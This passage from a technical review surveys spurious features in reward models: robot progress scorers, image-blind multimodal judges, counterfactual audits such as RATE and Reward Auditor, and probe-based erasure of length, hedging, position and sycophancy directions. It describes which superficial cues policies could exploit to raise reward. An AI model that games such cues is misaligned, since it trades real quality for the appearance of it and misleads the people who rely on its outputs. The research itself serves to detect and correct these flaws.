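Policies also learned faster than with the original reward or with goal-baseline regularisation. However, these experiments started from encoders that the researchers had trained briefly on the true reward so that the policy could partly solve each task. In a separate test that started from an unmodified CLIP model, the CartPole policy learned the task only with structure-aware fine-tuning, so the method can sometimes work without that earlier training. The method cannot fix a model that fails to interpret the scene at all. It also removes only the dependencies that the engineer thinks to list, and it roughly doubled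 training time.

### Robot reward models in 2026

Many recent robot reward models are large vision-language models that output a progress score for a video instead of computing the cosine similarity between two embeddings. They still show both kinds of fault.

Wording is the clearest spurious feature. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored 2,390 real robot trajectories from 1 to 5 under 21,673 paraphrased instructions, after three language models had checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers counted a contradiction if the same trajectory received 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases turned an action into a goal state or the reverse, 60.7 per cent of trajectories received contradictory scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30.0 per cent with GPT-5.1 and 16.4 per cent with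 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Two smaller models from *RoboReward* (2026), trained to score robot trajectories, gave contradictory verdicts on only 8.6 and 11.4 per cent of trajectories. A trajectory counts towards these figures if even one of several paraphrases changes the verdict, so the rate per paraphrase was much lower. Still, when Jeung and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several trajectories, scores from models with fewer contradictions led to better choices than scores from other models with similar average error.

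Elapsed time is another possible shortcut. Training labels often assume that progress rises steadily through a successful demonstration, so a model can predict them from a frame's position in the video. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) counters this by reversing, freezing or rewinding some training clips and changing their labels to match. In testing, the models differed most on reversed clips, where the rank correlation with true progress was 0.32 to 0.53 for a model without this training and 0.85 to 0.89 for one with it.

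Other errors look more like insensitivity to meaning. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot should put an onion in a pot but puts an egg there. Two RoboReward models and two general models rated the attempt 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both credited a robot with further progress after it dropped a product into the wrong basket. These are single examples, so they do not show how common the errors are.

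Camera position is harder to classify as spurious or relevant. In another example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, most models assigned lower rewards when the wrist camera's view did not show a bottle opener going into a drawer. That is reasonable because the view omitted a causally relevant event. Changing the camera tests for spurious features only if both views show everything relevant to the task.

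In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate what matters for a task from camera shifts, lighting and background before computing a reward from video. On 12 Meta-World tasks, policies trained with only the simulator's own reward had a final success rate of 56.8 per cent. Adding the new reward raised this to 94.3 per cent, while adding two earlier video-based rewards lowered it to 39.9 and 13.1 per cent. The methods also differ in their training videos and in how they calculate rewards, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the background. Hwang and colleagues test this more directly by swapping backgrounds.

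### Judging answers without the picture

Reward models that judge answers about pictures can take a shortcut by ignoring the picture. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with a linear head, each on one of three datasets of preference pairs. Each pair had an image, a question and two answers. The models averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1 per cent on pairs from the other two.

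To isolate the shortcut, the researchers trained and tested the same kind of model with all the images removed. Accuracy within each dataset fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average. On POVID, one of the three datasets, the text-only model still scored 99.5 per cent. POVID's rejected answers were made by inserting false details into correct ones, often details that the question did not ask about. A model can therefore reject an answer for its irrelevant details without using the image. Text-only accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so length explains little of this result.

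They then used the text-only model to divide each unfamiliar test set into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The ordinary model, which was also given the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of this gap may arise because pairs that one model gets wrong are harder for any model. But the two models' scores were also correlated, which suggests that the ordinary model had learned much the same text patterns.

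Li and colleagues reduce the problem by training a text-only model alongside the main one. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are the two models' losses on a pair, the main model's loss on that pair gets the weight

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

A pair with losses of 1.5 for the text-only model and 0.5 for the main model gets a weight of 0.75, and a pair with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.25. This concentrates training on pairs where the text alone is not enough. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, recovering a little under half of the original gap. Accuracy on the training dataset fell from 91.4 to 90.2 per cent.

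The improvement also held when the reward model was used to choose the best of 64 answers. The starting score on MM-Vet, a test of visual understanding, was 43.4. Selection by an ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets lowered it to 39.9, while selection with reweighting raised it from 43.4 to 44.5.

The choice of rejected answers can also create or remove shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head on a frozen vision-language model to prefer a web caption to an altered copy, which might, for example, change a red fence to a blue one. When the rejected text was the caption of a different picture, the head learned to use length and style. Its accuracy was 99 per cent in training but 22.4 per cent on a length-sensitive part of the benchmark, where guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent.

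According to their analysis, when the embedding is frozen and training penalises large weights, the head's direction depends on an average of the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings, with more weight on pairs that the head still gets wrong. The choice of comparisons therefore matters a great deal, because any consistent difference in length or style affects the direction along with factual differences. The researchers also trained two heads on separate halves of the altered captions, divided by whether CLIP could detect the change. The heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 percentage points when judging whether answers described things not in the picture.

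## Counterfactual tests of language reward models

People who use a reward model built by someone else often cannot inspect its training data, and some can see its scores but not its embeddings. A counterfactual test needs only the scores. The tester rewrites a response to change one attribute, scores both versions and averages the difference over many responses. Hwang and colleagues apply the same idea to robot scenes by swapping colours.

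### The average effect of an attribute

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, take their definition from causal inference. Let $W$ be an attribute that a response either has (1) or lacks (0), such as being long. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of a response that differ only in $W$. The average treatment effect of $W$ on the reward $R$ is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

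An easier method is to sort existing responses by the attribute and compare the average reward of the two groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

The two quantities can have opposite signs. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5 for a long one, and that 80 per cent of the long answers in a test set are correct but only 40 per cent of the short ones. Long answers then average 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 points and short ones 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the model appears to favour length by 0.3. But making a short answer long without changing its correctness lowers its score by 0.5. Collecting more answers from the same source would not correct the error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.3 difference.

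An average can also hide effects that cancel. If padding raises the reward by one point on open questions and lowers it by one point on factual ones, the average effect on a test set with equal numbers of each is zero. Reber and colleagues therefore also calculate separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that did not, because shortening long answers may not exactly reverse the effect of lengthening short ones.

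With a linear head, the average effect on the reward is $w \cdot \bar\delta$, the inner product of the head's weights and the average shift in the embedding. Many shifts give the same average effect. If $w = (1, 0)$, average shifts of (1, 0) and (1, 5) both raise the reward by 1, although the second changes the embedding much more. The scores therefore show that the reward responds to the attribute, but not which directions in the embedding encode it.

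### Rewrites that change too much

Nobody can reliably produce two texts that differ in exactly one attribute. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to adjust one attribute of each response and change nothing else, but it also corrected spelling and tidied the formatting. In one test, they asked it to rewrite film reviews that began with a vowel so that they began with a consonant. A review full of typing errors scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 afterwards. The corrected spelling probably caused this 2-point increase, which a direct comparison of the scores would attribute to the change of first letter.

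Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, as it should. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is the result of rewriting $y$ so that the attribute has the value $w$, the estimate for a response that starts with the attribute is

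$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response that starts without the attribute, the estimate is $R(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$. RATE averages these differences over all responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it corrects spelling as often when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. Second, the reward is the sum of two parts, one for the properties the rewriter changes by accident and one for everything else. A typo would then lower the reward by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one.

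They tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the vowel test, they added more and more typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel. The comparison of group averages and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while RATE stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model because length should hardly affect its output. They changed the mix of reviews until every long one was positive and every short one negative. As length and sentiment became more correlated, the comparison of group averages rose and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, but RATE again stayed near zero.

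On several released reward models, comparing group averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also compared FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, with OffsetBias, a model designed to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases. OffsetBias had improved less on length by RATE's estimate than by the group averages, and RATE's results suggest it may have started to penalise complexity.

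The double rewrite does not help when the unwanted change depends on the direction of the rewrite. One sample response lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for a graduate. To make it negative, GPT-4o turned it into a list of what the degree cannot do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the meaning, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 as an effect of positive sentiment, but the negative version is probably also false. A reward model that responded only to accuracy could therefore appear to favour positive answers.

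Length has a similar problem, since a rewriter that makes an answer longer usually adds information. The result is best read as the effect of how GPT-4o lengthens answers. Reber and colleagues accept that the rewrite instruction partly defines the attribute, and they recommend reading samples of the rewrites to judge their quality.

### An audit of 26 reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a change to the text weakens a reward model's preference for the better response. For each preference pair, it calculates the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response before ($M$) and after ($M'$) the change. If the score difference within a pair falls from 2 to 1, this probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73, but accuracy stays the same because the preferred response still scores higher. The effect size is the average of $M - M'$ over all pairs divided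 by the standard deviation of these differences.

To judge whether an average drop could be due to chance, they use a permutation test. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference $M - M'$ would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the differences at random $B$ times and counts how often, $c$, the resulting test statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

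$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

This works even when the differences are not normally distributed, which was often the case. Running ten tests on every model would still produce some false alarms, so Zang and colleagues also adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.

The audit covered 26 reward models, most of them with a linear head. Five of the changes affect the prompt and five affect the responses. The table shows how many models had a significant drop (p below 0.05) on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

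| Change | Applied to | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Response | 4 |
| Markdown layout | Response | 9 |
| Synonyms | Response | 20 |
| Translation | Response | 22 |
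| Translation with a longer Markdown layout | Response | 11 |

At least one change to the prompt caused a significant drop in 15 models, and at least one change to the responses did so in 22. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models had significant drops from both kinds of change, but their results for individual models give 15. The models were much more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

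Zang and colleagues attribute the greater risk on the response side to reward models having overfitted to the wording, style and structure of winning responses. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests another reason. Both responses share the prompt, so anything that a stray username in the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels in the difference, whereas a change to the responses can affect one score more than the other.

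Translation and synonyms caused far more drops than layout or length, so style in the narrow sense also explains little of the result. A reward model trained mostly on English may be worse at judging answers in another language, and a badly chosen synonym can change what an answer means. These drops show that the model is fragile, but not that its reward relies on a spurious feature.

The test also counts only drops in the preference for the better response. For one Skywork model based on Llama 3.1, switching to a Markdown layout strengthened that preference, with an effect size of −0.49. This effect is larger in magnitude than most of the significant drops in the audit and shows that layout affects the scores, but the audit does not treat it as a risk.

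Zang and colleagues also chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies against each, one in the usual way and one with altered prompts and responses. They used GPT-5 to judge which policy gave better answers. The policy from the altered training won less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes probably makes this correlation stronger than it would be in a random sample. The experiment also measures robustness to the kinds of change used in the audit, so it does not show that high-risk models produce worse policies in ordinary training.

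### Attributes that nobody listed in advance

RATE and Reward Auditor can only test attributes that someone has thought to vary. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest attributes to test. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions, called mechanisms, of behaviours that might account for the difference, such as restating an equation before solving it.

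A second language model then tests each mechanism by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The mechanism passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's suggestions, then trained it to prefer mechanisms that had passed both tests over those that had not. For FsfairX, the second stage raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32.3 to 48.4 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for GPT-4o. A change of any size counts, so edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

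RewardExplainer does not use double rewrites, but testing in both directions gives some of the same protection. For example, if the editing model always polishes the text, which adds 0.5 to the score, and the mechanism itself has no effect, both edits raise the score by 0.5 and the mechanism fails the removal test. When the bonus is constant, a mechanism passes both tests only if its own effect is larger than the bonus.

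This protection fails when adding the behaviour also improves the content. One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring answer is muddled, saying that cattle have wings but cannot fly naturally. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the editor added a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate. To make a good answer less direct, the editor moved the same statement from the start to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. This is better evidence about directness because the content barely changed.

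He and colleagues then looked for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, using 50 response pairs. They kept mechanisms that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 filtered and merged these into six candidate biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using more formal or technical language
- repeating the user's own details
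- covering related topics that the user did not ask about
- using more assertive wording, such as "should" in place of "can"
- adding numerical statements of uncertainty

The evidence for each of the six mechanisms is thin. A mechanism could qualify from a single pair, and the disagreement with the human preference might come from a labelling mistake. He and colleagues do not give an average effect on new responses for any of the mechanisms. Some of these behaviours can also be useful, as when a well-founded range helps a reader judge how far to trust a forecast.

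The debiasing experiment tests indirectly whether the candidate biases matter. For each of three reward models, He and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs, left the preferred response alone and rewrote the rejected one to include a suspected bias. They then fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs and an equal number of unaltered ones, a form of counterfactual data augmentation. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all unaltered. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers.

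| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Unaltered pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | With debiasing pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Unaltered pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | With debiasing pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
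| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | Unaltered pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | With debiasing pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, the unaltered pairs alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of the gain. The debiasing pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added about 5 points over the control for FsfairX and 4 for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model gained very little on either benchmark. The results support the six candidates only as a group, because the training data mixed them.

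### Cues in a benchmark

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from a dataset instead of a reward model. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether a response has more than 300 words. The method runs each program on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns that predict the label in both one part of the data and a held-out part.

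Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. They did not run any reward model on it, so these results identify cues in the data but don't show whether a model relies on them. They measured the strength of a cue by its odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label with and without the pattern. Among the safety questions, responses with apologetic language had 25.5 times the odds of being chosen. In the Focus subset, responses with more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and those with more than three bullet points had 6.1 times the odds. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

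Some of these cues may not be spurious. An apology often comes with a refusal, and refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. Ravuru and Srivastava also describe the patterns as known biases of reward models, but the cues in Focus are the opposite of those biases, so a reward model that favoured long answers with many bullet points would do badly there. The cues still affect how to interpret a benchmark score, because a model could do well on Focus partly by marking down long answers.

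Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on text classifiers show why the presence of a cue in the data is not evidence that a model relies on it. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second had 5.4 times the odds of being contradictions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 78 examples to remove this pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The rewrites lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 7 percentage points on average but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

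A human reviewer checked 100 of GPT-4o's edits that had passed the automatic checks, half of them from a separate task on toxic comments, and found that six had changed the correct label. GPT-4o also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

A small sample can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. Removing the strongest cue in the sentence data, which had an odds ratio of 10, lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the cues that had significant effects. But the test used only 27 examples, and the effect was not significant for either network. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong cue need not influence a model, though the small sample could also explain it.

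## Linear probes and the removal of directions from the embedding

A tester with access to the embedding as well as the scores can search the embedding for a suspected attribute, such as whether an answer is long. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding. Researchers fit the probe to labelled examples while the reward model stays fixed, then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. Most probes are linear, meaning they predict the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.

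An accurate probe shows only that the embedding encodes the attribute, not that the reward depends on it. Fitting and testing the probe don't involve the reward head's weights, so two reward models with the same embedding but different heads would give identical probe results.

### Checks on a probe

Even the weaker conclusion needs some care. If 90 per cent of the test answers are long, a probe that always predicts "long" is right 90 per cent of the time. A probe with many adjustable weights can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a second probe of the same kind on a control task, in which the labels are random, and compared the two:

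$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in a review of interpretability research that such a result leaves unclear whether the probe found the attribute or used something else.

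Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74 per cent on a control task that assigned each distinct word a random part of speech. This made it the least selective probe on that measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An embedding that identifies the word already contains enough information to learn such labels, so a high score need not be due to the probe alone.

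A more specific control can rule out a single alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Whether a state helped depended partly on its position in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes beat them in all 50 cases. For a reward model, shuffling the length labels among answers to the same question would show whether a probe detects length or only the kind of question that tends to get long answers.

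Researchers can also run the same probe on the language model that the reward model started from. If the probe does as well there, the attribute was present before reward training.

### Six attributes in released reward models

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench from such probes in *Probing Preference Representations*. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute, they train a linear classifier on the final embeddings of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and use it to predict the labels of about 1,000 new ones. The easy version has two classes per attribute, such as succinct and verbose, and the hard version has three.

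The table compares accuracy on the easy version for one reward model and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language model it was built from.

| Attribute | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reward model (GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 |
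| Average | 75.2 | 79.6 |

Apart from harmlessness, most of what the probes detected in the reward model was already in the language model. The complexity figures may not reflect the embeddings. Five of the other reward models score exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, which suggests that about 91 per cent of the test responses have the same label and that the probes learned to always predict that label.

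Probe accuracy predicted how useful a reward model was in training. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two language models and five amounts of preference data, and optimised a policy against each. For every attribute, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that attribute. For overall quality the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test how well a reward model ranks pairs. But the ten models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and increasing either probably improves many things at once. The correlation supports using MRMBench to choose between reward models, but it does not identify which attributes a reward relies on.

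A second method, inference-time probing, is meant to do that. Huo and colleagues cluster the embeddings of labelled examples for each attribute and find each cluster's centre. When the model scores a new response, they measure the distance from the response's embedding to each centre and interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that attribute. This inference is weak because the distance, like a probe's accuracy, does not depend on the head's weights.

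The distances are more convincing as a measure of how familiar a response is. During policy training, the researchers discarded responses whose embeddings were far from every centre. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

### Erasing a direction

To test whether the reward uses an attribute, researchers can remove the attribute's direction from the embedding and score the responses again. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues find the direction by taking the difference of means. They average the embeddings of examples that have the attribute ($\bar h^+$) and of examples that lack it ($\bar h^-$), subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. They then subtract the part of each embedding that lies along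 this direction:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the embedding has no component left along $p$. To erase several directions, the method first makes them perpendicular to one another and then subtracts the component along each in turn.

With a linear head, the new score is

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

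Erasure therefore changes the scores only if $w \cdot p$ is not zero. Subtracting $\alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p$ from the head's weights instead gives the same scores, so a developer can make the correction once, without retraining.

With a linear reward head, fully erasing $p$ always makes the two groups' average rewards equal on the examples used to compute $p$, because the difference between the groups' average embeddings lies entirely along $p$. Testing whether the correction works therefore requires new examples.

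### A clean direction and a contaminated one

The earlier example, with one coordinate for correctness and one for confidence, shows what can go wrong. Each coordinate is +1 or −1, and the reward is 0.6 × correct + 1 × confident, so a wrong confident answer scores higher than a correct hesitant one. The table gives the scores before and after erasing each of two directions.

| Answer | Original reward | After erasing (0, 1) | After erasing (0.6, 0.8) |
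|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Correct and hesitant | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.17 |
| Wrong and hesitant | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.02 |

Erasing the direction (0, 1), which contains only confidence, leaves a reward that depends on correctness alone. The correct hesitant answer then scores 0.6 and the wrong confident one scores −0.6. Erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two properties, in effect changes the head's weights from (0.6, 1) to about (−0.10, 0.07), so correctness now lowers the score. Both wrong answers then beat both correct ones, and the correct hesitant answer comes last.

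A mixed direction like this arises when the examples differ in more than the intended attribute. If seven of eight confident examples are correct but only one of eight hesitant examples is, the difference of means is (1.5, 2), which points along (0.6, 0.8). If the figures are 80 and 20 per cent, the difference is (1.2, 2), which is parallel to the head's weights, so erasing that direction would reduce every score to zero.

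A fitted classifier can also rely on features other than the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes did so even in a setting designed to favour learning only the intended feature. Matched examples help more. Fein and colleagues compare versions of the same answer to a question, so that correctness cancels when they subtract the averages.

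### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four are recent models that score well on benchmarks, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from AllenAI. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

For the length test, they built triplets of answers to GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) from these attempts. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to make it longer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to the incorrect one.

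| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, length erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama (8B) | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not separate correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7 per cent accuracy came from scoring long answers higher. The newer models instead gave correct solutions lower scores for being long. Erasing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of them, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the short solutions changed by less than one point in all four newer models.

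Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. The rewriting may also have contributed. The prompt asked a small model for a solution at least two to three times as long with the same answer, and such padding can make an explanation harder to follow or introduce mistakes.

On RewardBench2, the newer models' rewards still correlated positively with length, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.47. This is compatible with a penalty for padding, since longer answers in a varied collection may also be better. Erasure lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model and raised it slightly for the others, as one would expect if it removed a preference for length from the DeBERTa model and a penalty for length from the others.

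### Hedging and position

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of expressed uncertainty by comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four sets of questions. Hedging the correct answer made the reward models less likely to prefer it to an incorrect answer stated directly. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After erasure, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

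On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama originally preferred the direct wording 99.7 per cent of the time when it could identify the right answer and 98.6 per cent when it could not. After erasure, the figures were 65.4 and 33.7 per cent. The fixed penalty for hedging had apparently masked a sensible tendency to favour directness on questions the model could answer.

Full erasure can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how closely the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with getting the question right. Full erasure of the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. Half-strength erasure left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged.

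An answer's position in a list also affected its reward. When the correct answer to a GSM8K question moved between options A and D, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Erasure reduced this to 4.3. The standard deviation fell less for AllenAI-Llama, from 10.8 to 7.9, and barely changed for Skywork-Llama, from 7.6 to 7.7. Erasure therefore only partly corrected position bias, although Fein and colleagues group it with the biases that linear erasure can correct.

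### Side effects of erasure

Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after erasing length or position and did not change after erasing uncertainty. The uncertainty correction also worked on this benchmark. In the 257 cases where it changed which response the reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4.

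However, accuracy can stay almost the same even when the rewards change a lot. For Skywork-Llama, erasing the uncertainty direction reduced the average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy went from 89.4 to 89.3 per cent. Much of the original difference therefore lay along a direction that hedging shares with other properties. In reinforcement learning, smaller reward differences would make a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting policy relatively stronger, unless the developer rescaled the rewards.

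The researchers used the rewards to choose the best of 64 answers, but did not train policies. On GSM8K, erasing length raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Sycophancy and model style

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They first looked only at questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the share of cases in which the models preferred agreement ranged from 24 per cent for Skywork-Qwen (8B) to 63 per cent for DeBERTa.

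Erasing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement made reward models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestions in many cases, but it could also make them less likely to follow correct ones. On BigBench, a varied set of tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen (8B) followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, and the rate at which it followed correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. Fein and colleagues conclude that the embedding entangles agreement with useful signals. However, some loss would occur even if the direction captured only agreement, because a user's correct suggestion is useful on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The AllenAI-Llama result on GSM8K is better evidence of entanglement, because erasing the direction raised the rate at which the model followed wrong suggestions from 75.6 to 88.7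 per cent.

The other resistant bias is a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's writing. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. To measure how typical a response was of one model in particular, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from that model's own, then correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations do not separate style from quality, because responses typical of a good model may be better. Rewriting the same responses in another model's style and comparing the rewards would be a stronger test.

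Fein and colleagues further supported the division into simple and complex biases with iterative nullspace projection. They fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, erased its direction and fitted another classifier to what was left. If a single direction holds all the linear information, the second classifier should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

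| Attribute | First classifier | After erasing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
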